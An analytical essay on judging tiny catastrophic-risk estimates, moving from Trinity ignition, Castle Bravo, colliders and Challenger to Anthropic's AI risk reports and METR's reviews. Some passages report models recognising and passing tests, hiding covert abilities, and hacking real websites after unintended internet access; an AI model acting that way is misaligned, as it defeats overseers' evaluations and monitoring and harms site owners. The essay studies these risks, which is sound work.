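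Bethe rejected the story. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities", and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he added that Compton had never seen the calculations. (Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which doesn't match Buck's own text.) But Bethe had been less absolute soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

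There is good reason to doubt that Buck's figure of three in a million came from a calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues compared rates of energy gain and loss, which gives a safety factor, not a probability. The figure could only have come from someone's judgment about how likely the inputs or the reasoning were to be wrong.

The formula from Ord and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. Bethe was talking about the chance of ignition if the physics was right, and that chance was zero. In 1945, a person who had not checked the physics could reasonably have given ignition a small probability, because the physicists might have made a mistake. The two views are consistent, and today's evidence supports Bethe's. But that doesn't mean Compton, or anyone else in 1945, was entitled to Bethe's later certainty without having done the work.

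### Fallout and Castle Bravo

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The air did not ignite, but the explosion produced a large cloud of radioactive fallout. The planners had taken some precautions against fallout. They chose a remote site, preferred one with little wind, and had a medical team on hand. But nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles, and the Army did not evacuate those nearby. After the war, officials wrote safety guidelines, based partly on data from the test, that would have required evacuation at those distances. The project's chief medical officer soon recommended keeping future tests at least 150 miles from populated areas.

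The physicists correctly answered the most frightening question, whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, but this did not protect the people living downwind from fallout. Fallout was a more familiar hazard, and reducing it required weather forecasts, radiation measurements and perhaps some trucks to move people. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with the test needed to know about both dangers, because being right about ignition did not show that the preparations for fallout were adequate.

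Nine years later, American scientists made a serious mistake in a calculation about fusion itself. On March 1, 1954, they tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

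The designers understood the general theory, but their model left out an important reaction. A wider margin of error on the lithium-6 figures would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because the missing energy came from elsewhere. Ord therefore doubts that the Manhattan Project really managed the risk of ignition. He argues that the chance of a major error ought to have been below 1%, yet scientists with more knowledge and time later made such an error in a somewhat similar calculation.

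However, Castle Bravo is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is famous because the calculation failed, and to estimate an error rate we would also need to count similar calculations that succeeded. Castle Bravo's designers also wanted an accurate prediction, which could turn out too high or too low, whereas the physicists studying ignition only needed to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they deliberately exaggerated the gains. Their conclusion could still hold despite a fairly large error, provided they had not missed a whole process.

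### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle physicists faced a similar question when they built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. These machines smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that the collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A third fear was that the collisions might make empty space collapse into a different state.

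The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions destroyed worlds, astronomers should see the results. This natural experiment is larger than any a laboratory could run, and it doesn't require physicists to know exactly what a strangelet would do.

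The match between cosmic rays and colliders is imperfect, though. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies away at great speed, whereas a collider's beams meet head-on and can leave something moving slowly enough to react with the matter around it. A 1999 analysis therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets they made would eventually drift into forming stars and destroy them, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. The analysis put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year. But Ord and colleagues point out that the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, over a million times the figure it produced.

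In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. If collisions regularly destroyed planets, everyone able to ask the question would still live on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They used estimates of when planets form to correct for this and put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The collider was apparently safe all along, but until then its operators had relied on a flawed argument without knowing it.

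Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes the LHC might produce would not endanger the Earth. They argued first that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have revealed any danger. If both of those arguments failed, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars still showed that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. A mistake in one argument would not undermine the others unless all three relied on the same faulty assumption.

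Giddings and Mangano did not give a probability of disaster in their paper, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. A theory can imply a probability that small, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence about the world.

Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the LHC. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the project, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the total chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

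A physicist could reply that 0.15% is far too high. Finding an error in a safety report only takes us back to what we believed before reading it, which doesn't make the feared disaster likely. Most imagined ways for an experiment to destroy the world are probably wrong for reasons unrelated to any particular safety argument. This is reasonable, but it needs its own defense, and Ord and colleagues wanted people from outside physics to help examine such questions before anyone relied on the result.

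### Is the chance of error just another guess?

Critics can object that this approach replaces the experts' calculation with two guesses. Nobody can measure how often arguments like the one for the LHC turn out to be flawed, and it is even harder to say how likely disaster would be if this one were flawed. Different guesses also give very different answers, as the table shows for a stated risk of one in a billion.

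| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

The totals range over more than four orders of magnitude, so the critics are right that the formula doesn't produce a precise probability. But taking the experts' figure at face value also means guessing that their argument has no chance of being wrong, or that an error would not matter, and that guess is harder to defend than any row in the table. Ord and colleagues accept that their inputs are difficult to estimate, but argue that even crude values can show when a very small figure deserves little trust.

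They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should accept the stated figure of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

Being unable to prove that something is safe isn't reason enough to forbid it. Dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but so could holding on to it, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. The collider fears were different because physicists could describe a possible mechanism. People can also reduce the risk of relying on a flawed safety argument by adding a second, independent one. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But true independence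 is hard to achieve, since two teams with the same training may make the same mistake.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI developers have no settled theory for calculating whether a release is safe. The Manhattan Project physicists had never seen nitrogen burn, but they knew the forces between nuclei and could calculate how quickly hot air would lose energy. Touzet and colleagues describe advanced AI models as "grown" from data and computing power, without a blueprint that explains their internal logic. Engineers can't predict what a model will do when a hospital connects it to patient records by examining the billions of numbers that make it up.

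This also makes it harder to know which assumptions are cautious. In 1946, the physicists knew from theory which direction was worse, so they could exaggerate the danger by assuming a higher fusion rate. AI testers can do something similar when they remove a model's safeguards or assume that users will bring out more ability than they found in tests. But they can't be sure these assumptions are the ones that matter. Ord also notes that people mean different things by "conservative" in discussing AI. Many AI researchers use it for the assumption that progress will be no faster than expected, while safety experts use it for the assumption that progress may be faster.

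AI has no close equivalent of cosmic rays either. The nearest thing is the record of earlier releases, in which huge numbers of people used less capable models without causing a catastrophe. That record is useful evidence about ordinary misuse, but much weaker evidence about the abilities that make a new model worrying, because the earlier models lacked them. Touzet and colleagues warn that a model's behavior in laboratory tests may not carry over to other settings either. They add that a test score measures a source of danger, and that estimating the probability of harm also requires assumptions about who will use the model and what defenses they will meet.

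All this suggests that arguments about AI safety fail more often than arguments about colliders, though nobody knows how much more often. Suppose a company estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a release would lead to catastrophe. If its reasoning had a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, the overall chance would be about one in 480, or about 21 times the company's estimate. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why an AI company would need unusually strong support for a very low risk estimate, whether it gives a number or a rating in words.

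High estimates also need to be adjusted for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. Tegmark, who helped to correct the collider argument, has called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer reports that his own calculations put the threat from such a system at 90%. If his argument had a 20% chance of being flawed, and the danger in that case were 10%, the combined figure would be 74%, which is noticeably lower but still alarming.

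Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the industry as "sailing in unknown waters". Tegmark's proposal could still be useful, because companies would have to write down their assumptions and outsiders could challenge them. But the resulting number would be a judgment about the quality of an argument, much as Compton's three in a million must have been if he ever gave that figure. Readers could easily miss this if the number looked precise.

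AI companies have one advantage over the collider physicists, which is that they can learn from smaller failures. A collider would either destroy the Earth or not, so its operators had no smaller version of the disaster to study. AI models fail in many smaller ways, and Ord and colleagues recommend using frequent, minor accidents to check the reasoning behind estimates of rare, major ones. The break-in at Hugging Face provided such a check by showing that OpenAI had misjudged which work most needed monitoring. The company's engineers could then extend the monitoring, but they also had reason to ask which of its other safety arguments relied on the same judgment about where the danger lay.

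## Confidence in preparation: what safety evidence can support

When a company has finished testing a model, its leaders may say that they found no danger, that they have ruled danger out, or that they cannot rule it out. "We found no danger" reports the result of a search, and it can be true even if the search was brief. "We have ruled danger out" is a stronger claim about the model itself, and supporting it requires showing that the tests would have revealed the danger if it existed. "We cannot rule it out" means that the tests fall short of that standard, not that anyone has seen the danger or thinks it likely.

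These statements also differ in who has to prove what. If a company may release a model whenever its tests find nothing, critics who suspect a problem have to prove it, usually without access to the model. A company that has to rule the danger out must show that its tests were good enough. AI companies have sometimes accepted this heavier burden. In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026.

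The heavier burden, taken literally, is impossible to meet because no test can show that a model will never fail. A company can only rule out failure rates above some figure, and it should state that figure.

### What a clean record proves

In a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors a quick way to estimate how high the failure rate could still be when a series of trials has produced no failures. Their method, the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of trials. The result is roughly the highest failure rate consistent with the trials, at 95% confidence.

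The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and the usual cutoff for "too surprising" is 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

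After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If a million people then use the model once each, there could be 10,000 failures or none, and the trials can't show which. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to one failure in a million uses. A single failure in n trials would raise that limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

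The 300 trials therefore support three true statements that would leave very different impressions in a press release. The company found no failures. It has ruled out a failure rate much above 1%, at the usual level of confidence. It can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a model that fails that often would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time.

### When the tests are unlike the uses

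The rule of three assumes that each trial adds new information. If testers write ten requests and rephrase each of them 30 times, they have 300 results but perhaps only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

It also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what users will do. Suppose one use in 1,000 is of a kind that no tester tried, and the model fails in a fifth of those cases. A million uses will then produce about 200 failures. Testers could run three million trials on the other kinds of use without a failure and calculate an upper limit of one failure per million uses, but the actual rate would be about 200 times higher. Attackers make this worse because they look for cases in which the model fails. Once an attacker finds one, the average failure rate across ordinary users is a poor guide to how much harm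 that person can do.

Passing a test can also be weaker evidence of safety when a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model passes an alignment test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model would recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the model would probably recognize it again.

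Tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring when the model fails. They stop being useful when models get nearly everything right, because they can no longer show further improvement. By 2026 this was a common problem in measuring how well models do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied these abilities for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities were also getting harder to measure.

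### The thousandfold gap at NASA

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated around one in 100, and managers around one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

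Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th, so both groups had seen the same 24 successes. By the rule of three, the failure rate after 24 clean flights could still be as high as about 12%. The record hardly favored either side, because a shuttle with the engineers' failure rate would get through 24 flights about 79% of the time, and one with the managers' rate would almost always do so. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support a rate of one in 100,000 from flights alone.

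The history of other rockets provided better evidence. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below one in 100 but doubted the technology of the time could achieve one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in disaster, a rate of about one in 68.

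Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several of the 24 flights, and a seal of that kind later failed on Challenger. Managers had counted those flights as successes because the shuttles returned safely. An engineer could equally have counted them as partial failures, because the seals were never supposed to erode at all.

Feynman's comparison shows that an organization can hold two risk estimates a thousandfold apart without anyone having to reconcile them, though it doesn't show that engineers always see danger more clearly than managers. At one meeting, Feynman asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a main engine failure would keep a flight from being completed. The engineers wrote figures of about one in 200 or one in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, and when pressed gave one in 100,000. The disagreement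 came out because Feynman asked each person separately for a number.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic states its overall risk verdicts in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for the company's later reports, put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covered sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. The highest of its four risk ratings was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", for novel weapons.

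Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April. The table shows how the verdicts on misalignment and automated research developed.

| Report | Misalignment or sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Not covered |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
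| Anthropic, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Not covered |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Low | Low, with less confidence than before |

Alongside its April verdict, Anthropic acknowledged that it was giving less weight to the good record of its earlier models. That record had been reassuring because a new model built in much the same way would probably behave in much the same way, but Mythos Preview was a large step up in ability. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

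In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described their alignment risk as "low", and the company changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document. The August report, which covered Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model known as Model 2, raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic had not found a dangerous goal in either model. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's argument supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real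 websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only during a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI. This weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed a problem, whatever the models are like.

Raising a rating for this reason is sensible because it makes some allowance for the argument being wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but points out that the old one didn't follow from the argument. One of the report's eight claims is that the risk from *deliberately engineered* misalignment is low. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the total couldn't have been "very low".

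Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the February report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That likelihood matters more than the changed rating, because even a harmless omission is evidence of how carefully Anthropic checked what the report should cover.

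Anthropic was less confident than before about automated research because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes the report. Anthropic was right to say so. But if the tests can't detect further gains, the "low" rating must rest on something else, and much of the dispute between Anthropic and its reviewers was about what that was.

### What the outside reviewers found

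METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, was fairly favorable and found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented". METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed a different argument. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

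Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought it 45% likely would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. Even if all 16 employees answered honestly, their answers can't support a verdict of "very low".

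Five of the 16 employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had come to doubt the model's abilities on reflection. METR had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured them. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and people may answer more reassuringly in a conversation with colleagues than in a survey. Employees could also tell from the survey's title that it concerned a safety threshold, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

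Anthropic wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of them had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had in effect counted a missing answer as a no. METR left this objection out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

METR objected more broadly that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. People might still choose the direction while models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results. By July, Anthropic's threshold covered a doubling in the pace of progress as well as the full replacement of its researchers.

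METR accepted the verdict mostly because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. The public use is good evidence that the verdict was correct, but it came after the release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

In October, METR gave its opinion of the August verdict on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. In Mowshowitz's summary, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

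METR had much better access for its work on automated research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data and found that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's judgment concerned only progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure.

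In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low on July 15, the date the August report covered, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of the report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

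Anthropic had a reason for the public wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a measurement with that much uncertainty can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Not yet" implies that the company had found itself safely below the threshold, when its estimate was more or less at it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain.

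Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May and October reviews. To its credit, it did not veto or redact anything, even in a review that called its evidence inadequate. But a veto still weakens favorable reviews more than critical ones, because a reader who sees only good reviews can't tell whether the company blocked the bad ones, and a company has no obvious motive to invent criticism of itself.

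### Meeting a threshold in advance

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's assessment came out the same week. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to declare the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

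The policy allows a forecast of faster research to trigger precautions, and there is a good argument for this. Measuring the pace of research takes months, so a company that waits for clear evidence of acceleration may get it only after much more capable models are already in use. The rule also shifts the burden of proof, because nobody has to show that research has accelerated before the company acts as if it has.

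However, the declaration does not settle the disagreement about the summer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic could accept in November that it had crossed the threshold without conceding that its August report should have said so. The date matters because crossing the threshold can make outside review of a risk report compulsory. METR reviewed the August report anyway, but its findings arrived almost three months later.

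### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is meant to prevent some of these disputes by making the developer write out its whole safety argument before it acts. Britain adopted the approach for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended requiring operators to show a regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards of each installation. The rules on an inspector's checklist may not cover the hazard that destroys a platform. Safety cases depend less on such rules, which makes them attractive for AI, where the technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

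The August risk report has much of this structure. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it knows about and kinds it might have missed. For each, the risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would be expected to cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Eight claims support the conclusion. Mowshowitz could therefore say exactly where the argument seemed weak, which an outsider can't do with a bare "low". He accepted, for now, that the models probably lack strong covert abilities. He rejected the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from pervasive, undetected misalignment, because missing it would mean that Anthropic had badly misunderstood its own models.

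In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use in a safety case: that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. Anthropic's February verdict on automated research relied on the first kind, incapability. This is the easiest kind to test, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Once it fails, developers must rely on their controls or on the model's good behavior, and a clean test record is weaker evidence for either of these.

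The engineer Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The worst example is probably the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Royal Air Force had a recently completed safety case for the Nimrod, which should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases".

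Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the August report, which assesses eight specific ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. He argues that if a company lists dangers and builds defenses against each one, its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle a danger it had not thought of. Anthropic could answer that it has to start somewhere, and that one of its eight claims is explicitly that the list is sufficient, so anyone who disagrees knows which claim to reject. But the claims also depend on each other, so they offer much less protection than eight independent ones would. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models do have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims fail too.

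Leveson's remedy is to look for evidence that the system is *unsafe*. Ord similarly suggested that the Manhattan Project could have assigned a team to argue against going ahead. Whoever does this work needs full access to the evidence and the freedom to publish the result. METR had neither when it reviewed the August verdict on misalignment. In November it had the access but could not publish most of the evidence that mattered.

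## Rules for deciding when the outcome is unknown

Two board members can agree that a model's risk is "low" and still disagree about releasing it, because one accepts more danger or trusts the estimate more than the other. They need a decision rule to turn the estimate into a choice, and the main rules often lead to opposite choices.

To compare the rules, suppose that releasing a model gains society 10 units of benefit if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that it is harmful. Never releasing it is worth 0.

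### Expected value

An option's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Releasing the model has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so someone who chooses by expected value would release it. They would not release it if the chance of harm were above about 9.1%.

The rule gives weight to small chances of enormous outcomes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he doesn't know how worried to be. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, because more than eight billion people are alive. The 0.1 is the weak point in this calculation, since nobody knows how much an institute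 of mathematicians would reduce the risk. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would still save about 8,000 lives in expectation, but nobody can tell whether the chance for a project of this kind is one in a million or one in a billion.

Maximizing expected value can also mean accepting gambles that almost nobody would take. Imagine a bet that doubles the world's welfare with a probability of 51% and otherwise destroys the world. Its expected value is slightly positive every time, yet if someone took it ten times in a row, the chance that anyone survived would be about one in 840. A defender of the rule can answer that no technology doubles welfare, because each extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. That is a good answer, but the choice then depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, which economists also dispute.

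### Worst-case rules

Under maximin, the decider ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Releasing the model could lose 100 and shelving it loses nothing, so the decider shelves it even if the chance of harm is one in a trillion.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to maximin in 1975. In his example, someone in New York has a dull, badly paid job and an offer of a much better one in Chicago. Taking the offer means flying, and the plane could crash. Under maximin, this person should keep the bad job. Followed consistently, the rule would exclude nearly everything people do.

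Comparing worst cases also doesn't help when every option could end equally badly. If a rival might release an equally harmful model anyway, the worst case is a loss of 100 whether the company releases or not. Many people at AI companies think they are in that position.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more moderate rule in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*. They wanted to explain a preference that the strategist Daniel Ellsberg had described in 1961. Offered a prize for drawing a ball of a chosen color, most people prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, whichever color they have to draw. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain this, because red and black can't both have a probability below half.

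Gilboa and Schmeidler let the decider hold a range of probabilities. The decider finds each option's lowest expected value across that range, then picks the option for which this lowest value is highest. Suppose the company can say only that the chance of harm is between 1% and 15%. The expected value of releasing then ranges from 8.9 down to −6.5, so the company holds back. If it can narrow the range to between 1% and 8%, the lowest expected value is 1.2, and it releases.

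This is a sensible way to treat a poorly measured risk, and it rewards companies for research that narrows the range. But only the top of the range matters, so analysts can set it at 10% if they want to block a release or 9% if they want to allow it, and the data will rarely show which figure is right.

### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the weak version of the precautionary principle is uncontroversial. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A government can follow this rule and still permit almost anything, because the rule doesn't specify how strong the measures should be.

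Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that took this approach to AI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because holding back carries risks too. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain leaves patients exposed to the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If the principle forbids any choice that might do serious harm, it can forbid both acting and not acting. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they apply the principle only to dangers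 that are vivid to them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting the precautionary principle to cases where the decider has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and risks an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. He borrowed these conditions from John Rawls and added that the feared outcome must be realistic. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a consistency test that rules out a precaution if the same principle, applied with the same standard of evidence, would forbid that precaution. Sunstein also came to accept special caution about catastrophic and irreversible harms.

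Gardiner's version is hard to use for AI because it applies only when people care little about gains beyond what they have now. People who hope AI will cure cancer care a great deal about such gains, so they could accept everything else Gardiner says and deny that the principle applies. Steel's test is more useful because it requires both sides to state their evidence. Anyone who would stop a release because of a speculative route to catastrophe must also reject a delay that could lead to catastrophe by an equally speculative route.

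Safety engineers rarely rely on a single rule. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine hard guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. A reactor's designers must show that it withstands certain accidents, however unlikely, before they weigh the remaining risks by likelihood. Capability thresholds are an attempt to do the same for AI. But developers can't give a hard guarantee without understanding how the system works, and AI models are too opaque for that, so in practice even the limits meant to be firm depend on estimates.

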